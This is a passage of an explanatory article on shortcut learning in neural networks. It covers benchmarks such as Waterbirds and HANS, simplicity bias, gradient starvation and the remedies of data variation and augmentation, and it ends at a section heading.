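# Shortcut learning in neural networks, and whether comparing examples or varying the data reduces it

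## What shortcut learning is and how it is detected

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. It turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cow". To train it, people collect examples and give each one a label, which is the right answer for that example. A training procedure then changes the parameters step by step to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. The trained network implements a decision rule that nobody wrote down. This rule assigns an output to any input of the right format, including inputs that were not among the collected examples.

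Many rules can fit the same examples. Suppose that every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and no other animal does. A rule that detects cows and a rule that detects grass then make the same predictions on those photographs, so they have the same loss. A shortcut is a decision rule, like the grass rule, that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. Shortcut learning happens when training produces such a rule. The shape of the cow is a core feature, a property of the input that determines the label in the intended way. The grass is a shortcut feature, which is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it.

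Researchers have proposed two broad remedies. The first is to vary the training data until the shortcut no longer helps the network predict the correct label. The second is to train the network on comparisons between examples, such as a cow and a horse in the same field, so that it has to use the differences between the animals. It is hard to establish whether the second remedy adds anything to the first, and the answer depends on how one tests for shortcuts.

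Researchers usually shuffle their data, train a network on one part and test it on the rest, so that training and test examples come independently from the same probability distribution. This is called an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test. It does not detect shortcuts. If cows stand on grass in the training images, they also stand on grass in the test images, so a network that recognizes cows by the grass passes. An o.o.d. ("out-of-distribution") test uses data that differ systematically from the training data, such as images of cows on a beach.

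### Stars and moons

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the standard demonstration in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, which grouped many separate failures under the name "shortcut learning". They generated 4,000 training images of 200 by 200 pixels, half with a star and half with a moon. Stars appeared at random places in the top right or bottom left quarter of the image, and moons in the top left or bottom right. In the 2,000 test images, either shape could appear anywhere.

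They then trained a plain fully connected network, with three layers of 1,024 units, to tell the two apart. It classified 100% of the training images correctly and 51.0% of the test images, where guessing gives 50%. The network had learned location, though shape would have solved the training task equally well. In *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version of the article published in The Gradient, three of the researchers write that both solutions were valid under the training set-up, so there was no reason to expect the network to learn the one that people find natural.

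A second network, trained on the same images, scored 100% on both sets. It was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small filters across the whole image. It then averaged the results over all positions, which discarded most of the information about location. The rule a network learned therefore depended on its architecture, the loss and the optimisation method as well as the data.

The experiment does not quite establish that the convolutional network learned shape. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the moons were smaller than the stars, so counting white pixels also solves the task. An out-of-distribution test exposes only shortcuts whose features it changes, and moving the shapes does not change the pixel count. Ruling out counting would require varying the size of the shapes as well.

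The article sorts decision rules into four nested sets, and stars and moons supply an example of each.

1. All possible rules, including useless ones. "Answer star whenever there is a white pixel" fails even on the training images, because moons contain white pixels too.
2. Rules that fit the training data. Some of these overfit: a rule that memorised the 4,000 images one by one would fail on fresh images of the same kind.
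3. Rules that also pass an i.i.d. test. Location, pixel count and shape all belong here.
4. The intended solution, which also passes o.o.d. tests. Here that is shape.

A shortcut is a rule that is in the third set but not the fourth. People decide which rule is intended, and the data do not contain that decision. Nobody can write down the intended rule for a task as complex as recognising objects, which is why people train networks instead.

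### Cows, chest X-rays and sentences

The cow is the stock example of a shortcut, but the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) illustrated the problem by running three photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. The tagger correctly labelled a cow in a pasture with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For the remaining photograph, its labels included "mammal" but not "cow".

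They trained a network on 13,553 images from camera traps (fixed cameras that a passing animal sets off) at ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on other images from those locations and on images from nine new ones. After they removed the empty frames, the error rate was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones, although the mix of species was similar overall. Cropping each image to a box around the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%. The rate still more than doubled at the new locations, whereas cropping should have closed most of this relative gap if the background were the whole problem. Lighting and viewpoint also change from camera to camera, and a box still contains some background. The collection is still used to test geographic shift, for example in *WildIng* (2026), which pairs it with images from the Serengeti.

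The hospital case is better documented. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a random scan with pneumonia higher than a random scan without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on scans from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached 0.931 on new scans from those two systems, but 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

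Much of the 0.931 may come from recognizing the hospital rather than pneumonia. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai scan as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH scan reaches 0.861. On each hospital system separately, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the pneumonia network scored only 0.805 and 0.733. A network trained to identify the hospital from the scan was right more than 99.9% of the time for both systems. Geirhos and colleagues note that one visible clue was a hospital-specific metal token.

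Zech's group also varied the suspected cause, the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospital systems that supplied the training data. They drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on scans from Indiana as on scans from the two training systems. When one system's rate was about ten times the other's, the network did better on scans from the training systems but not on those from Indiana. This comes close to showing that the correlation between hospital system and pneumonia caused the shortcut. However, only 39 of the Indiana scans showed pneumonia, so a modest drop in performance there could easily have gone unnoticed.

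In language tasks, the cue can be the words that two sentences share. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks answered "yes" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occurred in the premise. In MNLI, a large training set for the task, they counted 2,158 examples that supported this rule and 261 that contradicted it. About half of those 261 had a negation in the premise only, so a network could handle that half by also learning a crude rule about negation.

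The researchers generated 30,000 sentence pairs, a test set called HANS, in which the word-overlap rule is right for half the pairs and wrong for the rest. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not imply it. BERT, then a leading language model, scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, it scored at least 95% where the rule gave the correct answer, but only 4% to 16%, depending on the type of sentence, where the rule gave the wrong one. Untrained human annotators also found HANS hard, scoring 76%, but they made mistakes about equally often on both halves, which suggests that difficulty alone does not explain BERT's results.

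### Tests that separate the cue from the label

All these tests break the link between the shortcut feature and the label, then measure whether accuracy falls. Some make the feature random, as with the stars and moons, and others make it point to the wrong answer, as in half of HANS. Testing on data from a new place, such as Indiana or an unfamiliar camera location, is more realistic but less informative, because many things change at once and it is hard to tell which of them lowered accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues add that a good out-of-distribution test needs a well-defined right answer (white noise would be a change of distribution, but has none) and should be difficult for most current models.

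The benchmarks they list as useful test networks in different ways. ImageNet-C applies fifteen kinds of corruption, such as noise, to ordinary test photographs. ObjectNet makes controlled changes to background, rotation and viewpoint. PACS tests a network on a visual style absent from its training data, such as cartoons. Cue-conflict images show, for example, a cat with the texture of an elephant's skin, and the test records whether the network names the cat or the elephant.

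The same approach can be used to test general-purpose models. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 questions about photographs on which a misleading feature seemed to have caused an error, such as an umbrella on a sunny day when the question is about the weather. For each question they generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. They tested fifteen vision-language models from 2025 or earlier. On the images with the misleading feature, the best model, o4-mini, scored 51%, compared with 82% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Every model did worse than guessing on the original 124 photographs, but the selection process exaggerates this result. GPT-4o had already answered these questions wrongly, and a question stayed in the set only if the misleading feature lowered at least one of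 three models' scores by 30 points or more. The benchmark therefore shows that large and varied training data had not removed shortcuts from these models, but not how common those shortcuts are.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Much of the research on remedies relies on a single artificial dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Each image is labeled waterbird or landbird, and the shortcut feature is whether the background shows water or land. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. *ExMap* (2024) lists the sizes of the four groups that make up the 4,795 training images: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. The 240 images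 in the two mismatched groups are counterexamples, meaning training examples in which the shortcut feature points to the wrong label. Researchers still use the dataset widely, for example in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025).

Mismatches are rare, so they barely affect average accuracy. The invented counts below are for a test set of 1,000 images with roughly the same proportions as the training data.

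| Group | Images | Correct: trained network | Correct: rule that uses only the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 730 | 720 | 730 |
| Landbird on water | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Waterbird on land | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Waterbird on water | 220 | 209 | 220 |
| All | 1,000 | 965 | 950 |

Average accuracy is 965/1,000, or 96.5%, for the network and 95.0% for a rule that uses only the background. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any combination of label and shortcut feature. It is 6/10, or 60%, for the network and zero for the background rule. Waterbirds on land make up 1% of the images, so misclassifying all of them lowers average accuracy by at most one percentage point.

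A worst group of ten images would also make for a noisy measurement, because a single bird moves the score by ten points. Sagawa and colleagues therefore built a test set in which each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. They then reweighted the groups to the training proportions whenever they reported an average. Their results for ordinary training, on Waterbirds and two other datasets that have become standard, look like this:

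| Dataset | Label | Shortcut feature | Training examples | Smallest group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Kind of bird | Background | 4,795 | 56 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Implied, neutral or contradictory | Words such as "never" | 206,175 | 1,521 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

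On Waterbirds, the network had classified every training image correctly, including all 240 counterexamples, without learning a rule that carried over to new birds in the same situation. When the researchers stopped training early, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but accuracy on the worst group fell to 6.7%. Anyone who checked only the average would have missed nearly all of this failure. Methods that give the rare groups more weight can raise worst-group accuracy considerably using the same images, which suggests that the images contain enough information about birds.

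### What "more diverse data" can mean

People who recommend more diverse data may mean any of four things, and these do not have the same effect on a shortcut.

The simplest is to add more examples. Ten times as many Waterbirds images, collected in the same way, would contain 560 waterbirds on land instead of 56, which may well help. But the background would still predict the label 95% of the time. The stars and moons images include no counterexamples, so the same rules would still fit if there were ten times as many. Geirhos and colleagues argue that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude.

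Varying the data can also mean including more values of a feature, such as harbours and rivers as well as oceans and lakes, or more species of duck. More variety in the birds could make the core feature easier to pick out, but if waterbirds are still the ones shown on water, adding more kinds of water could just as well produce a better detector of water.

A third meaning is that the shortcut feature and the label are independent. If half the birds of each kind stand on water, the background carries no information about the label, and a rule that uses only the background does no better than one that ignores the image. This targets the shortcut directly, but someone has to know which feature to balance. The added data can also introduce a new correlation while breaking the old one. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT scored 100% on HANS. When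 they left some sentence types out of the additions, BERT scored zero on passive sentences where the correct answer was "implied", probably because the only passive sentences added were cases of "not implied".

Finally, diversity can mean more environments, where an environment is a subset of the data collected under its own conditions, such as one hospital or one camera position. More environments do not guarantee that features such as the hospital system are independent of the label. In X-rays from a single hospital system, the system's identity cannot predict pneumonia because it is the same for every image. Pooling two systems with very different rates of pneumonia made it predictive, so adding an environment created the shortcut. Zech and colleagues also found that the pooled network scored higher in Indiana (0.815) than the networks trained on one system alone (0.725 and 0.756). The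 second system may have improved the network's predictions while also introducing a shortcut, although the margins of error overlap and the pooled network had more training images.

### How comparison can enter training

In ordinary, or pooled, training the loss is an average over single examples:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label, f the network, and ℓ the loss on one example. The sum does not depend on how the examples are related. Two photographs of the same duck on different backgrounds contribute to it in the same way as photographs of two different ducks. Comparisons between examples can be added at three points.

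Comparison can enter through the input. The network receives several examples at once, f(x₁, x₂), and has to produce an answer that depends on both, such as which of two birds is the waterbird or whether they are the same kind. A language model whose prompt contains several solved examples is in a similar position. Having several examples does not by itself force the network to compare them, because it may be able to answer from one.

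It can enter through the loss. The network still processes one example at a time, but the loss gains a term that relates examples, for instance

L + λ Σ ‖h(xᵢ) − h(xⱼ)‖²

where h(x) is the representation, the list of numbers that the network computes from x on the way to its answer, λ sets the weight of the term, and the sum runs over pairs that ought to be alike. A contrastive loss does this and also pushes apart the representations of pairs that ought to differ. Much depends on who picks the pairs. If the paired ducks stand on different backgrounds, information about the background makes the term larger. If both always stand on water, the term does nothing against the shortcut.

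Comparison can also enter through the data alone. A counterfactual pair consists of two examples that differ by a minimal edit that changes the label. One pair might show the same lake with a duck and then with a sparrow. Another might contain "the judge was paid by the actor" and "the actor was paid by the judge", each followed by the claim that the actor paid the judge. A rule that uses only the lake, or only the set of words, gives the same answer for both examples in a pair, so it gets one wrong. But if the two are then added to the training set as ordinary examples, the loss is the pooled one above, which does not depend on how the examples were paired. Strictly speaking, this is a way to make the shortcut feature independent of the label. Exemplar comparison in the full sense, training in which the network must use the relation between two or more examples, requires a change to the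 input or to the loss.

### The question to be settled

The question is whether a network trained by comparing examples does better on an out-of-distribution test, or on the worst group, than one trained by pooling them, when both have the same labelled examples and computing budget.

Both conditions are easy to violate by accident. A network that processes two images per answer may use twice the computation, in which case the other network should be trained for longer. Comparison also often relies on extra knowledge, such as which photographs show the same kind of bird on different backgrounds. Pooled training can use that knowledge too, by balancing the groups. For the same reason, both networks should be tuned on the same validation set. Sagawa and colleagues chose their settings on validation images with balanced backgrounds, and warn that a skewed set would probably make the choice noisier.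 With counterfactual pairs, a researcher who adds 1,000 edited examples and reports an improvement over the original data has measured the effect of having 1,000 more examples. Measuring the effect of pairing would require adding 1,000 new, unpaired counterexamples to the other network's training data.

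## Why networks learn the easier cue first

When several rules fit the training data, as location and shape did for the stars and moons, networks with quite different designs tend to rely on the same cues, usually the easy ones.

### Equally good cues

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images in which several cues matched the label perfectly, then tested them on images in which the cues disagreed. They used DSprites, a collection of computer-drawn shapes on a black background, and added colour. In the training images, colour, scale, shape and orientation varied together. Each cue had three values, one for each of three labels, so any one cue was enough for perfect accuracy. The test images contained every combination of cue values. If a network relies only on colour, its answers should match the colour in 100% of these images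 and each of the other cues in 33.3%, the rate for guessing.

The results came close to that. The researchers trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network called ResNet20 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. All three networks' answers followed colour almost every time. The ResNet also relied somewhat on scale, shape and orientation, in that order, while the other two were at chance on everything but colour. Ten runs from different random starting parameters gave much the same ranking. When the researchers removed colour from the matched cues, scale became dominant.

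To find out what sets colour apart, the researchers trained ResNets of different widths to label images by one cue alone, and recorded how many parameters a network needed to bring its training error below 1%. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, and no network they tried was large enough. The networks used the cues in this same order. The researchers argue that far more parameter settings implement a simple rule than a complex one, so training from a random start is more likely to arrive at a simple rule.

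Parameter counts are a rough measure of complexity, and four cues in one artificial dataset are a small sample. The results on photographs of faces were less clear. Networks followed ethnicity more than gender, and gender more than age, but none of the three explained their perfect accuracy on images where the cues agreed, so they had probably found another cue that nobody had labelled.

### A simple cue can beat a better one

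Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) found that this bias can affect which cue a network learns even when the cues are not equally good. The paper measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy the feature allows. A linear feature needs one, because all positive examples lie on one side of a threshold. In a "5-slab" feature, the labels alternate over five intervals, so the boundary needs four.

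In one experiment, researchers trained networks on data with one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, each of which determined the label perfectly. They then shuffled the values of chosen features among the examples, which broke those features' link to the label. The networks' accuracy fell to chance when the linear feature was shuffled, but their predictions didn't change when all 49 slab features were. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples, which shows that they could learn the slab features.

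In a harsher version of the experiment, the linear feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while the 7-slab features always did. Fully connected networks still relied on the linear feature alone. They scored 94% to 95% on an i.i.d. test, so the bias lowered accuracy even without any change in the data. Their training accuracy was 98.4% to 99.9%, higher than the linear feature alone allows, so they had fitted most of its exceptions in a way that did not generalize to new examples.

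The same thing happened with images. The researchers placed a handwritten 0 above each photograph of a car and a 1 above each photograph of a truck. Four standard architectures used only the digit, although a network can tell these cars and trucks apart with 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

Alternating intervals bear little resemblance to the shape of a bird, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that real shortcut features are simple in their sense. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later rigorously defined the bias and established it for networks with a single layer between input and output.

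### Predictivity and availability

A feature can also be easy to use because it takes up much of the input. In a photograph of a bird, the background usually covers more pixels than the bird. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. The typical shortcut feature is more available than the core feature but less predictive.

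The researchers generated 3,200 training examples, each a list of 100 numbers that combined a core signal with a shortcut signal. The core feature predicted the correct label 90% of the time. They varied how often the shortcut feature did so, and made it more available to the network by multiplying its signal. Some reliance on a feature that is right 85% of the time can be sensible, so they counted as bias only the reliance on the shortcut beyond that of a statistically optimal classifier.

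When both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, networks relied too heavily on the more available one. With enough amplification, this also happened when the shortcut feature was less predictive, for example at 85% predictivity and 64 times the size. Deeper networks were more biased toward the more available feature. In images containing a coloured circle and a coloured square, a standard convolutional network relied too much on the larger object, even when its colour predicted the label less reliably.

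On Waterbirds, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds rose when the researchers made the background less available by enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or taking out the background's colour. The background was just as predictive as before, so it is possible to weaken a shortcut without adding counterexamples.

Their theory covers very wide networks with two layers. It compares the product aμ for the two features, where a is the size of a feature and μ is how far apart it puts the two classes, which increases with predictivity. A network with ReLU units, the usual nonlinear kind, is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product, so size can make up for lower predictivity. A linear network does not have this bias. The theorem is weaker evidence than the experiments, because it relies on several approximations and the difference in sensitivity appears only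 in the ninth derivative.

### A two-feature example

A model with two weights can show how training can start in the wrong direction. The label y is +1 or −1. The core feature is x₁ = y, which is always right. The shortcut feature is x₂ = 3y in 95% of the examples and −3y in the other 5%, the counterexamples. The model predicts the label from the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The margin is y(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), which is positive when the prediction is correct, and the logistic loss on an example is ln(1 + e^(−margin)).

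In a gradient step, each example pushes the weights in the direction (yx₁, yx₂) with strength 1/(1 + e^margin). At zero weights the strength is ½ for every example. The average of yx₁ is 1, and the average of yx₂ is 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3 = 2.7. One step over the full dataset at a learning rate of 1 therefore gives

w = ½ × (1, 2.7) = (0.5, 1.35).

An ordinary example now has margin 0.5 + 4.05 = 4.55. A counterexample has margin 0.5 − 4.05 = −3.55, so the model misclassifies it. The shortcut feature received the larger weight, despite being less reliable, because it is three times as large. If it had been independent of the label, its average would have been zero and the first step would have left its weight at zero.

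The next step begins to correct the mistake, moving the weights to (0.56, 1.23). Each ordinary example now contributes to the gradient with a strength of only 0.01, compared with 0.97 for each counterexample, so the counterexamples supply most of the gradient despite being only 5% of the data. The model first classifies them correctly after 23 steps, when the weights are about (1.87, 0.61).

If a linear rule can separate the classes, gradient descent on this loss approaches, as training continues, the direction of the maximum-margin solution, the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Without counterexamples, the only condition is w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that meet it are (0.1, 0.3). This solution misclassifies a counterexample, whose margin would be 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Including a single counterexample in the training data adds the condition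 w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1. Adding the two conditions gives w₁ ≥ 1, and the solution becomes (1, 0), which ignores the shortcut.

One counterexample in a million would therefore be enough, given unlimited training. But training approaches this limit extremely slowly. In the example with 5% counterexamples, the shortcut weight settles at about 0.49, where the two kinds of example balance, and never reaches zero. Its relative influence shrinks only because the core weight keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps.

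Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed this set-up for a shortcut feature of any size and reliability. They proved that its contribution relative to the core feature's shrinks only like 1/ln t, where t is training time, and that a stronger correlation between the shortcut and the label slows this further. To look for the effect in neural networks, they took two copies of a set of images, one in which the shortcut feature matched the label and one in which it contradicted the label, and repeated the matching copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Repeating images does not change the maximum-margin solution, but the networks still became more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut feature.

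The size of a feature affects the final linear rule when the classes are separable, as they are in this example. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models have little bias towards available features, but neither feature in their synthetic data was perfect, so no linear rule separated the classes. The best weights are then finite, and tripling the size of a feature divides its weight by three, so the rule stays the same.

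### Gradient starvation

Ordinary examples make up 95% of the data above, and the core feature is right in all of them. After one step, they barely change the core feature's weight because the shortcut feature already classifies them with high confidence. This is called gradient starvation, where learning one feature removes the gradient the network would have used to learn another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) coined the term for frequent features that slow down the learning of rarer ones.

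*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) gives a general definition of gradient starvation, in which one feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength, assuming the network is so wide that its output is nearly linear in its parameters.

One illustration uses two crescents of points in a plane. At first no straight line could separate the crescents, and a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift, a straight line could just separate them, and the network learned to use only the horizontal coordinate. Neither longer training nor several common forms of regularisation (methods that discourage overfitting) restored the curved boundary. Some losses counter this by limiting how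 confident a network becomes. Contrastive losses have a related problem called feature suppression.

Another of their experiments is weaker evidence for starvation. They trained a network on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images, then reversed the correlation. Accuracy fell to 23.7%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the shape of the digit predicts the label only 75% of the time. Colour was the better predictor during training, so a method that minimised training error would have used it even without starvation.

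### Memorised counterexamples

Counterexamples make the two-feature model rely on the harder cue because it has no other way to fit them. A large network can often fit them by using details that occur in only one training image, such as a particular speck in a photograph.

The example needs only a small change to show this. Give each counterexample an extra feature of its own, with size 10, which is zero for all other examples. The model can now keep the shortcut and correct its exceptions one at a time. The maximum-margin solution depends on how many there are:

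| Counterexamples in training | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Margin on a new counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.29 | −0.74 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.22 | −0.32 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

All three solutions classify every training example correctly, but the first two fail on new counterexamples, which lack the extra features. A single counterexample is no longer enough to change the answer, even with unlimited training. It takes 23, and would take 89 if the extra features were twice as large.

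Puli, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), with random noise in place of the extra features. Their linear model had 300 inputs: a core feature that always matched the label, a shortcut feature ten times as large that matched it 90% of the time, and 298 inputs of pure noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly. On test data where the shortcut feature matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

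Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin solution itself relies more on the shortcut feature than on the core feature when there are few enough counterexamples relative to the noise inputs and the shortcut feature is large enough. Slow convergence is therefore not the main reason for the shortcut here. Their model had fewer parameters than training examples, so a model does not have to be oversized for this to happen. It only needs enough spare capacity to memorise about 100 counterexamples.

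Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, tested how network size affects error on rare groups of images. They trained models of increasing size, giving rare groups extra weight in the loss so that each group, defined by its label and shortcut feature, counted equally. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit every training image had more than 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had 26.6%, compared with at least 42.4% for models that fitted every training image. Average error fell as size increased on both datasets.

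One explanation is that training favours ways of fitting the data that require less memorising. A model that uses the shortcut feature has to memorise only the counterexamples, whereas one that uses a noisy core feature has to memorise every example in which the noise misleads it, and there can be far more of these.

This account depends on the core feature being noisy, but Nagarajan and colleagues found a related effect when it predicts the label perfectly. In their image data, fitting more examples with core features required larger weights. A network could therefore keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for most of the data and the core features for the few counterexamples.

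These results depend heavily on the proportions of the groups. In simulations with balanced groups, larger models did better on the worst group. When Sagawa and colleagues kept 3.4% of the CelebA images to make the groups equal in size, a large network's worst-group error was only 15.1%. Using a small network does not fix the problem by itself, because worst-group error was high at every network size when rare groups were not given extra weight.

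### Work from 2025 and 2026

Predictivity and availability can be set separately in synthetic data, but they are not independent on the measure used in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026). The paper describes shortcut features through the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation of how a wide network learns. In its experiments, the measured availability of a shortcut feature rose with the feature's correlation with the label. The measure can miss a shortcut that a network learns later than another one, as happened on Waterbirds.

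*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on a shortcut feature and error on i.i.d. test data. In the setting it analyses, using the shortcut can lower this error, so choosing a model by its i.i.d. score may favour one that relies on the shortcut.

There is less evidence on current large models. Scimeca's group found the same reliance on colour in a small vision transformer as in older designs, so the bias is not limited to convolutional networks. In SpuriVerse, misleading features lowered the accuracy of vision-language models, but the results do not show whether this was because the features were simple, large, or good predictors in the training data.

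## The view that varied data removes shortcuts

Training favours an easy cue only if the cue lowers the loss. Grass helps a cow detector because the cows in its training photographs are on grass. If the photographs showed cows and horses in the same fields and on the same beaches, grass would be useless for telling them apart, however easy it is to detect. On this view, the fault lies in the data, and the remedy is to vary the data so that the shortcut feature no longer predicts the label. The network, the loss and the training procedure can stay the same.

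Suppose that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and that a partly trained network can tell them apart by shape 70% of the time. Suppose also that the background matches the bird in 95% of images, and that errors from shape and background are independent. A bird with a waterbird-like shape on water is then a waterbird with a probability of about 98%, so learning to detect water immediately reduces the loss. If the background matches the bird only half the time, the probability stays at 70% on any background, and the network can reduce the loss further only by learning more about birds.

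To put this generally, let v be the shortcut feature, y the label, and s whatever partial information about the core feature the network has extracted so far. If v is independent of s and y together, then

p(y | s, v) = p(y | s),

so knowing v never improves the best prediction, at any stage of training. Methods that leave the correlation in the data have a harder job, because they must discourage a rule that still works on the training examples.

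A finite dataset will still contain some correlation by chance, typically about 1/√n for n examples, or 0.01 for 10,000. This chance correlation shrinks as the dataset grows, so adding examples helps once the systematic correlation is gone. Two results described earlier fit the argument. When the two hospital systems had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on, and BERT scored 100% on HANS after training on sentence pairs that contradicted the word-overlap rule.

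### Collection, augmentation and simulation

People can remove the correlation between bird and background when they collect the data, by photographing each kind of bird on each background. This gives real images, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten objects, ten backgrounds and ten camera positions make 1,000. Collectors don't need every combination to make these factors independent, but they do need to choose among them without a pattern. Web-scale datasets rely on a looser version of this idea, in which correlations from many sources may partly cancel.

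Augmentation alters existing examples and keeps their labels. If a program gives every bird a randomly chosen background, the new background is independent of the label because the program ignored the label when choosing. The edit has to remove the old cue completely and leave the core feature intact. A program that cuts out birds carelessly might leave a fringe of water around each duck, and the network could use the fringe. (Counterfactual pairs work differently, since their edits change the label.)

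In *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) augmented videos of robot arms with a generator that changes the background or lighting of recorded demonstrations. The generator uses an outline of the original scene to keep the movements the same, so the recorded actions still fit. They report that a suitable mixture of real and generated video raised success rates in unfamiliar conditions by over 54%, but too much generated video can dilute the real demonstrations and make training unstable.

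In a simulator, a random number generator can set the lighting, textures and positions separately for every example. A correlation then arises only if the designer builds one in or forgets to randomise something. The simulated scenes must also resemble real scenes closely enough for the learned rule to work on both.

### Replacing texture with paint

The best-known use of augmentation against a shortcut involves ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested people and networks on 1,280 cue-conflict images, such as a cat with elephant skin. When the answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, and ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, chose it 22% of the time.

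The researchers then built Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434. This kept the overall shapes but replaced the original textures with ones unrelated to the label. To check that texture was no longer enough to classify the images, they used a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The correct label was among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images, but only 10.0% of the stylised ones.

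The researchers took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on the stylised images. It then chose the shape 81% of the time. It also did well on both kinds of image, again counting an answer as correct if it was among the five best guesses:

| Training images | Tested on ImageNet | Tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 92.9% | 16.4% |
| ImageNet, then Stylized-ImageNet | 82.6% | 79.0% |

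The networks in both rows had the same architecture, so the preference for texture came from the data. The second network's earlier training on ordinary photographs may have contributed to its 82.6%. Training on both sets together also reduced error on ImageNet-C, a test of corrupted photographs, from 76.7 to 69.3 on the test's standard scale, although neither set contained those corruptions.

The 81% may overstate the change, because Geirhos and colleagues also made their conflict images by style transfer, so a network trained on stylised images had seen something similar. They used a different transfer method for the test to limit this problem, and the ImageNet-C result does not depend on the conflict images.

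Removing texture also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs, where texture is informative. The network retrained on stylised images gave the right label as its first guess 60.2% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. A network trained on both sets and then fine-tuned on ImageNet reached 76.7%, but its additional training could explain the small gain. Brochu (2019), in *Increasing Shape Bias in ImageNet-Trained Networks Using Transfer Learning and Domain-Adversarial Methods*, applied the method to four datasets and added a training term meant to strengthen the effect. Shape bias and robustness increased, but accuracy did not.

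### Moving the coin

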